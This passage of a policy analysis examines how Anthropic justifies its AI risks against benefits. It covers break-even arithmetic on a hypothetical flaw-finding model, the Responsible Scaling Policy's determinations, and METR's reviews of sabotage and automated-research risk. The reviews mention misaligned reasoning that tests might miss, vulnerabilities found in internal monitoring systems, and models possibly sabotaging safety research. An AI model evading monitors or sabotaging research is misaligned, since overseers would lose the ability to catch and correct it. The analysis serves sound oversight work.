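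Ratings of "high" or "critical" can also be wrong. Anthropic reported that in an early batch of 1,752 findings Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Even a correct rating is a poor guide to the chance of an attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains that the most widely used scoring system is based on the flaw's own characteristics and largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it in a given setting.

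Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated other findings of Anthropic's own. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November to correct this counting error. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's records and took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. That would reduce the benefit, since those flaws would have come to light anyway, but Anthropic counting its own findings twice is not evidence of it.

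Repairs are the main bottleneck. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck counted fewer patched flaws, 217, because it used the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. A patch protects only the people who install it. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

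On 16 November, Anthropic cut its wait before publishing details of a serious flaw from 90 days to 30 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). For other flaws, the wait is now 45 days. This should push maintainers to work faster, but where they can't, attackers will get the details sooner. A benefit estimate should therefore subtract any attacks that the programme makes easier.

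The hardest thing to estimate is how many of the flaws attackers would have used. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that the programme worked because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers reached them. The figure also excludes undetected attacks. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the flaws with similar ones that took much longer to repair.

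Attackers' access to AI affects both sides of the comparison. If attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, they would have exploited more of them without the repairs, so each repair prevents more harm. But if a developer sells this ability to both attackers and defenders, its own model would have enabled some of the harm that the repairs prevent. According to Anthropic's threat report, AI helps attackers at every stage of an attack, so patching flaws addresses only part of the problem. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

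### Comparing without a common unit

Sometimes one option has less risk and more benefit than another, so nobody has to decide how much risk a benefit is worth. If one safeguard stops more attackers than another and blocks fewer legitimate users, the developer should choose it.

Options usually trade benefit against risk, but ranking them can still narrow the question. Suppose that releasing the flaw-finding model only to vetted security teams keeps 80% of the benefit of a general release and only 10% of the risk. The developer must then decide whether the last fifth of the benefit is worth nine tenths of the risk. The general release adds $8 million in benefit and $4.5 million in risk, so it is better. If the risk is twice the estimate, the added risk is $9 million and the vetted release is better. A ranking can't show whether even the best option is acceptable, so a developer also needs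 a limit.

In a break-even analysis, the developer calculates what the most uncertain number would have to be for benefits and harms to be equal, rather than estimating the number itself. The developer then judges whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. The flaw-finding model's $40 million benefit would equal its expected harm if the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack were 4%. The developer estimated that chance at 0.5% and the outside laboratory at 0.8%, so they disagree about the exact risk but agree that it is below 4%.

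The same method works when the benefit is the uncertain part. Imagine that the invented developer doesn't know how much damage its model prevents, but its results so far match Anthropic's 629 patched flaws. Assume that half of those patches make a difference, because the rest never reach users or would have come just as soon without the model. That leaves about 315. Benefits and harms are equal when

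damage per exploited flaw = expected harm ÷ (315 × chance of exploitation).

The chance of exploitation here means the chance that attackers would have used a given flaw within a year if nobody had patched it. At VulnCheck's rate of 0.45%, the patches would prevent about 1.4 exploited flaws a year. If the model's expected harm is $5 million, it breaks even if each of those flaws would have caused about $3.5 million in damage.

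| Chance of exploitation | Break-even damage if expected harm is $5m | Break-even damage if expected harm is $50m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $16m | $159m |
| 0.45% | $3.5m | $35m |
| 5% | $0.3m | $3.2m |

An expert may not know the average cost of an exploited flaw but still be confident that it is between $0.3 million and $159 million. The release passes the comparison at the lower figure and fails at the higher one. In between, the result depends on rare disasters. One attack on the scale of NotPetya among 1,000 exploited flaws would raise the average by $10 million, enough to determine the result in several cells of the table.

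The table also serves as a sensitivity test, showing which assumptions could change the decision. Going from the lowest chance of exploitation to the highest changes the break-even figure 50-fold. If 80% of the patches made a difference instead of half, the figure would fall by less than 40%. The developer should therefore focus on finding out how often attackers exploit unpatched flaws rather than on refining its count of patches. It should also vary several inputs together, because if attackers exploit more flaws, the model's expected harm is probably higher too.

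The developer's 1% limit would rule out every case in the last column anyway, since an expected harm of $50 million means a 5% chance of a $1 billion attack.

Break-even analysis helps much less with Anthropic's biological estimate. A model responsible for all of that risk would need benefits of more than $500 million a year at the low end and more than $200 billion at the high end. If its benefits were $10 billion a year, a more precise benefit figure would not show whether they outweighed the risk. The developer would have to narrow the risk estimate, strengthen its safeguards until even the high end was below $10 billion, or follow a rule it had already chosen for these cases, such as always using the high end.

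## What do published risk-benefit rationales contain?

A developer whose estimates can't settle the comparison still has to decide, and it can at least write down why it thought the benefits justified the risks. Anthropic has promised to do this since February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It calls the result a risk-benefit determination and has published two so far, the first only two sentences long. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. OpenAI and Meta also promise to publish their reasons for releasing a model, but neither company's framework requires a separate account of the benefits.

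### What Anthropic has to explain

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models, along with any internal model whose risks from misalignment or from automating AI research are significantly greater than those of earlier models. Under the current policy, Anthropic describes its evidence and safeguards for each main threat and assesses the remaining risk. It must then say whether it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why.

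The word "whether" allows for the answer no, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to do anything specific in that case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on any plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after that.

The timing of the determination isn't tied to model releases. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not of its benefits. The next determination could come months later, when customers already rely on the model. Anthropic does promise to discuss whether some past decisions still seem reasonable, but this covers models it has deployed internally.

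Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently on 8 July. It changed some capability thresholds and the rules on redactions and outside review, among other things, but it lists no change to the determination.

### Extra requirements for marginal risk

Anthropic must provide more detail if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly because its marginal risk is small. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment. It must also describe the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including the effects on its mission and safety research, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

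The last requirement follows from Anthropic's own argument. A company that can't hold back because of its rivals should be asking governments to restrain all of them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is doing less of this than its argument implies it should.

The level of approval depends on how much the company relies on marginal risk.

| Anthropic's case for going ahead | Extra analysis | Who must approve the report |
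|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Absolute risk is high, and marginal risk is a minor part of the case | Competitors, benefits, advocacy | The same two people |
| Absolute risk is high, and marginal risk plays a major role | Competitors, benefits, advocacy | Also the board and the Trust |
| Absolute risk is high, but the benefits alone justify it | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

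The last row looks like an oversight. If Anthropic argued that a very dangerous model was worth the risk because it would cure diseases, without mentioning its competitors, it would need neither the fuller benefits analysis nor the board's approval. It could close this gap by requiring both whenever it rates the absolute risk as high. The policy also doesn't define what counts as "high" or when marginal risk plays a "major role", so Anthropic decides both for itself.

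### Why an explanation replaced the limit

Anthropic gave up its promise to keep absolute risk acceptable mainly because of the collective-action problem, but Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it.

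That incentive mattered more as the judgements became harder. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the new policy, a company that thinks a risk is high can say so without having to stop.

Williams and Freund shared this worry. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals and decides what to redact, so it "will effectively be grading its own homework".

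Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change but came to accept it. A footnote in the old promise would have let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They thought the company would probably have used this exception rather than pause, and they preferred an honest explanation to a promise it wouldn't keep. That preference is reasonable if the explanation is detailed enough for someone to dispute.

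### Two sentences in February

The first Risk Report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from three of the four main threats as "very low". It rated the fourth, helping well-resourced groups develop new chemical or biological weapons, as "low" with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic gives its determination near the end. In the first sentence, it repeats that the risks are low but adds "acceleration dynamics" as a caveat that it finds difficult to analyse. In the second, it says it believes that its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

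A stray "while" leaves the second sentence unfinished. The executive summary has a complete version but omits the caveat about acceleration, which is a much more serious problem than the grammar. In that caveat, Anthropic had acknowledged that its work may help other developers, whose safeguards may be worse, build powerful AI sooner. They can train their models on Claude's outputs, work out how Anthropic achieved its results, or raise more money because Anthropic has shown that AI sells.

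Anthropic didn't find it obvious whether faster AI progress makes the world more or less safe. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The version most readers will see omits this uncertainty, which is one of the largest in the comparison.

Anthropic's account of the benefits is longer, at about four pages. It lists three things the company can do because it is at the frontier: direct AI towards especially useful work, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, literature search tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, and support for California's SB 53.

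Anthropic tried to count only the difference it makes beyond the rest of the industry, which avoids the mistake of comparing a model's full benefits with its marginal harm. For each threat, it also set out to consider what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Assessing risk this way would reveal the problem in the earlier example of the five developers.

But nobody could use the determination to check the decision, because it doesn't quantify the benefits. The number of scientists who used a tool measures its popularity, not what they discovered with it. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the benefits are twice as large as the risks or a thousand times as large.

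Nearly all the benefits are also attributed to Anthropic as a company rather than to Claude Opus 4.6. The same four pages would support releasing a model twice as dangerous if the release helped Anthropic stay at the frontier.

The implied alternative is that Anthropic stops being a frontier company, but most real decisions are about when to release a model, or to how many people. Suppose Anthropic's place at the frontier is worth $10 billion a year to the world, and delaying one model by two months would reduce Anthropic's chance of staying there by 1 percentage point. Avoiding the delay is then worth about $100 million a year, so counting the full $10 billion as the benefit of the release overstates it a hundredfold.

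Finally, Anthropic doesn't give a level of risk at which its answer would change. It says it treats benefits so briefly because it considers current risks low, and that the section "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise". If the expected harm is tiny, almost any benefit will exceed it, and a detailed estimate would be wasted effort.

However, this defence depends on the risk ratings being right. It also lets a company put off choosing how to count benefits until the risks are high and a valuable launch may depend on the result, which is a bad time to choose.

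### The same answer in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its detailed argument still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

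It again concluded that its development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. That may well be right, since large benefits could outweigh either level of risk. But a reader who takes "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 will think the risk has grown tenfold, while another may think it has only doubled. Because the rationale doesn't state how much risk would change the conclusion, neither reader can tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks by a smaller margin in August than in February.

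The list of benefits had changed more than the conclusion. By Mowshowitz's account, the new list included Anthropic's refusal to cross its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for several state safety laws, and its work on the character and welfare of its models. It also included the decision to delay a wide release of Claude Mythos Preview and share it through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix security flaws. The last item improves on the February list because it concerns a particular model and a choice between two ways of releasing it.

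Mowshowitz saw some merit in several of these claims, but thought Anthropic obviously couldn't be objective about whether its own work was worthwhile. He wasn't sure the benefits belonged in a risk report. He was much more positive about the rest of the document, in which Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing safety failures it could have kept private.

One of those failures affected the February determination. Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters didn't run on some of its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the traffic was labeled for internal use and came from roughly 50,000 people. He agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is that similar mistakes may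 exist elsewhere.

Anthropic had therefore judged the risks acceptable in February while one of its main safeguards had a major gap. The February report lists the filters among the safeguards against biological weapons, so a reader can tell which rating the discovery undermines. If a claim about the benefits turned out to be wrong, a reader couldn't tell how that affected Anthropic's conclusion, because Anthropic didn't tie the conclusion to any particular fact about them.

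The August report also revealed Model 2, an internal model that Axios described as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be too specialised for general use, or that Anthropic might fear its misuse or its effect on the AI race. The public bears some of the risk that someone steals such a model or that it sabotages safety research, but benefits only through whatever Anthropic later does with the results. In a separate rationale for Model 2, Anthropic would have to explain why that indirect benefit justifies the risk.

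Anthropic published more evidence of benefits two months later, in its *Public Benefit Report*. In Burkina Faso, for example, a team working with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the difference. So far this is a useful discovery, which would become a measurable benefit if it led to more women giving birth with skilled help.

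Anthropic plans to publish this account of benefits once a year. Readers who want to compare it with the Risk Reports have to combine documents written at different times and for different purposes.

### A rationale that fits on one page

A more useful rationale can be short. Readers can learn a lot from the FDA's table for new drugs, which sets out evidence and uncertainties side by side. The page below uses a similar format for the hypothetical model that finds software flaws. It includes figures from earlier sections and some new ones, such as the ranges.

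| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model to the general public on 1 March, with safeguards |
| Rule, fixed the previous September | No release above a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack; below that, expected benefit must exceed expected harm |
| Baseline | For both benefits and harms, a world in which nobody has a model this good at finding flaws |
| Risk | 0.5% a year with safeguards (plausible range 0.2% to 0.9%) and 2% without, based on simulated attacks and expert estimates |
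| Benefit | $40 million a year in damage avoided (plausible range $15 million to $60 million), based on a trial with 30 software owners |
| Who gains and who is exposed | Large companies gain most; small hospitals that install updates late face most of the attacks |
| Left out | The developer's revenue; other uses such as tutoring; any pressure on rivals to move faster |
| Alternatives considered | Two more months of testing; release to vetted security teams only; no release |
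| What would change the decision | A risk above 0.69% a year, or a benefit below $29 million a year, would favour more testing |
| Disagreement | The outside laboratory puts the risk at 0.8% |
| After release | Restrict the model to vetted teams if safeguards turn out to stop less than 56% of the risk |
| Approved by | The chief executive and the head of safety, who both own shares in the company |

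The row on what would change the decision takes the most work. Two more months of testing would cut the risk by two fifths, from 0.5% to 0.3%. If B is the yearly benefit and H the yearly expected harm, the delay costs the public two months of net benefit, or (B − H) ÷ 6. Over two years of use, the testing prevents 2 × 0.4 × H of harm. The two are equal when

B = 5.8 × H.

The developer should therefore keep testing if the benefit is less than 5.8 times the expected harm. With a benefit of $40 million, that means an expected harm above $6.9 million, or a risk above 0.69%. With an expected harm of $5 million, it means a benefit below $29 million.

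The laboratory's 0.8% estimate is higher than the first of these figures. If extra testing would still reduce the risk by 40%, the developer and the laboratory should prefer different options.

| Option | Net benefit over two years if the risk is 0.5% | Net benefit over two years if the risk is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| General release now | $70.0m | $64.0m |
| Two more months of testing, then general release | $68.2m | $65.1m |
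| Vetted security teams only | $63.0m | $62.4m |

The two still agree that the benefits outweigh the risks, and disagree only about whether to wait. An announcement saying only that "the benefits outweigh the risks" would have left out this disagreement.

The page also shows a weakness in the developer's rule. All three options keep the risk under 1% and do more good than harm, so the rule permits any of them, including the worst. A reviewer could reasonably ask the developer to either choose the option with the highest net benefit or explain why it chose another.

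Once the model is on the market, waiting is no longer an option, so the post-release row compares general access with vetted access. General access adds $8 million a year in benefit, but it also adds nine tenths of the expected harm. It stops being worthwhile when the risk passes about 0.89%. The risk without safeguards is 2%, so general access is worthwhile only if the safeguards stop at least 56% of that risk, and the developer had assumed they would stop 75%.

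For some models, a developer couldn't honestly fill in all the numbers. Anthropic's range for new biological weapons, for example, is so wide that any exact threshold for changing the decision would probably fall inside it. In such cases, the developer could instead name events that would make it reconsider, such as evidence that a weapons programme was using the model, or a way around the filters that went unfixed for more than a week. The rows for the baseline, alternatives, disagreement and omissions need no numbers, so Anthropic could have filled them in for both of its determinations.

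CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has evidently judged that six more weeks of work on safeguards are worth more than releasing the model six weeks earlier. Its next Risk Report, due by mid-February under the policy's timetable, will give it another opportunity to explain its reasoning. The report could state what Anthropic expected to lose by delaying, how much risk it expected to remove, and what progress would have satisfied it.

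## Can outside reviewers check the judgement?

Anthropic wrote both of its risk-benefit determinations itself, and no outside organisation appears to have published a formal review of either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's risk analysis. METR's access has grown from a report and some supporting files in 2025 to eleven weeks of interviews and internal data in 2026. In November it used that access to question whether Anthropic had already crossed one of its own thresholds.

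### From one report to eleven weeks

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and a critique of it by an internal Anthropic team. It also interviewed key employees, sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its conclusion would depend on, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

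METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. METR also reviewed what Anthropic had redacted, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with transparency, and whether any of the missing material mattered to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified.

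An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, so readers got a better report but couldn't see much of what had been wrong with it. METR didn't expect its process to catch a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026, for a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks that month attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities (METR's *Updates*), which reading a report wouldn't have revealed.

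The next review, published in May, was much more critical. It covered the claim in Anthropic's February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't do this was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if it had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

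METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. From Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who reported only a verdict on the risk rating would have hidden how poor the argument was, because the rating itself was right. This time METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see the faults even after Anthropic had corrected them.

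Another objection METR made in May, which turned out to be important, was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could take over all of it.

Two more reviews followed in the autumn, both of the August Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

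The review of automated research was much larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to try them. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered.

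### Had progress doubled?

Anthropic treats its threshold for automating AI research as met if a model could replace all of its researchers, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If models normally gain as much in a year as they would from a 9-fold increase in computing, the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. The baseline is either the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects the doubled rate.

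In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

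METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

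METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving by October, based partly on an index that combines many benchmark results.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
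| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look bigger than it was. METR's staff weren't unanimous about the overall judgement.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. At that share, if progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and other causes, such as hiring, would account for the rest. This would meet the policy's threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. If the policy counted only AI's contribution, overall progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to meet the threshold.

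METR published its findings on 5 November. That week, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the unredacted findings.

On 10 November, nine days before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic and METR therefore reached similar conclusions for different reasons, and Anthropic never conceded that its August statement was wrong. The filing may have helped to prompt the change, because a company can be liable to investors for leaving a known risk out of such a document. That gives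 it a reason to declare a threshold met when in doubt.

The disagreement was possible because the policy set a numerical threshold of two, which let METR compare Anthropic's public statement with its private figures. If the policy had referred only to "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic could have described its research as significantly faster, METR could have called the change dramatic, and nobody could have shown that the two statements conflicted.

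The dispute also exposed a flaw in the rule, which didn't specify how likely a doubling of progress had to be before Anthropic acted. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial next to an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic had reached the threshold in August depended on how it treated uncertainty. If Anthropic had promised to act once it saw at least a one-in-four chance that progress had doubled, its private estimate would probably have triggered the rule in August.

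### What the public still couldn't see

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

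The index scores were not redacted, but they are the weaker part of the case. Cotra explains that the redactions covered METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, along with many other signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also covered METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers can get anything from 1.1 to 2.9 from the public figures by changing the assumptions, and have to trust METR that the true figure is probably near two. METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

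Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. He defended the cuts as a way to protect trade secrets and avoid helping rival developers speed up their research. The second reason is a serious one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger that METR was measuring. But keeping the same details secret also helps Anthropic compete, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a given cut.

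Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if they were necessary to get any report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Another option is to give a second evaluator the same evidence and have it reach a conclusion without consulting METR. If both arrived at about two, the public would have more reason to believe that figure without learning any secrets.

Delay was also a problem. METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July, the date its verdict on the models applied to. If the rate of progress really had doubled, those four months of progress were equivalent to about eight months at the old rate.

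### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compared his proposal for evaluators inside AI companies with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

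Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture. These evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

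A month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR wasn't independent enough, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

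METR's November findings count against part of this criticism, because METR openly questioned a public claim Anthropic had made three months earlier. METR also has other sources of money, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. But Gyges is right about authority, as the comparison with banking shows.

| | Financial auditor | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
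|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company | The regulator, often from fees on banks | METR's donors |
| Who can end the access? | The company | Only the government | Anthropic |
| Can it demand evidence? | It can refuse to approve the accounts | Yes, by law | No |
| What does it publish? | A short opinion | Usually very little | Detailed findings, with redactions |
| Can it order changes? | No | Yes | No |

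METR tells the public more than a bank examiner usually does, but it can't make Anthropic do anything. An examiner who finds a bank taking too much risk can order it to stop without telling depositors why. For AI, an evaluator that could both inform the public and order a company to stop would be better than one that could do only one of these, and only a government could create it.

Legal authority and on-site access don't guarantee that outside reviewers will catch a problem. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on a set of trades, although its main regulator had about 65 examiners based at the bank. When the trading unit exceeded a numerical risk limit that January, the bank switched to a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk. A Senate investigation later found that the bank's routine reports had disclosed the breach but the examiners hadn't followed up. An AI developer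 that exceeded a limit on catastrophic risk could also switch to a method that gives a lower estimate, so an evaluator should watch for changes in the method as closely as for changes in the estimate.

### Nobody has to review the benefits

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can judge whether a report meets that definition, and the Trust can also request a review at any time.

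Anthropic's declaration of 10 November should therefore bring the next Risk Report closer to compulsory review. But the declaration concerned expected models, and review is compulsory when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold. Anthropic could argue that no current model is past it.

In a full review, the outside reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions. They must say whether it contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions. Anthropic's list of what reviewers must address doesn't include the risk-benefit determination.

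This gap is partly a matter of wording. Anthropic promises to share every section with at least one reviewer, and the statement that benefits justify the risks is surely a key claim, so a reviewer could dispute it. Published reviews have not yet done so. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes three reviews of sections of the Risk Reports, one on misalignment and two on automated research.

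The rules for choosing reviewers make the gap harder to close. Every reviewer must have significant experience with tests for dangerous AI abilities and behaviour, which is relevant to judging whether a model could sabotage its developer. But a health economist who could tell whether Claude had saved lives in a clinic would probably not qualify, nor would an insurance analyst who knows what software flaws cost. Anthropic also promises a yearly outside check of whether it has followed the policy, but this covers procedure, so a two-sentence determination would presumably pass.

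Reviewing the benefits as well as the risks can change a decision. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections estimated that its flaw-finding model would save software owners $40 million a year, based on a trial with 30 of them. Suppose a reviewer finds that most of the 30 had large security teams and patched flaws unusually fast, and that $25 million is more realistic for software owners in general. The model would still do more good than harm, but at its estimated risk, the developer's calculation favoured two more months of testing if the benefit was below $29 million.

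Financial auditors have methods for checking such estimates. A bank has to predict how many of its loans will fail, and its auditor can't know the answer either. Under international auditing standards, the auditor can test how the managers made the estimate, produce an independent range, or compare the estimate with what happened afterwards. The auditor also looks for signs of bias, such as assumptions that all favour the company.

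A reviewer could treat a risk-benefit determination in the same way. To assess the benefits, the reviewer would need people in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity who can estimate what would have happened without the model. Someone trained in decision analysis could check that the company had used the same baseline for benefits and harms and had compared realistic alternatives. They could check that the company had stated how much risk of mass death it thinks a medical advance is worth and had applied that answer consistently, but none of them could certify that the answer is right.

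Outside reviewers could have checked little of the benefit weighing in Anthropic's two published determinations, because neither includes a numerical estimate of the benefits. Anthropic would have to make that estimate before anyone could audit it.

### Towards a profession of AI auditors

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In an audit, as they define it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

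They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period. At the highest level, auditors would verify claims continuously, using methods that work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, during which the company could decline requests, were much closer to the lowest level than the highest.

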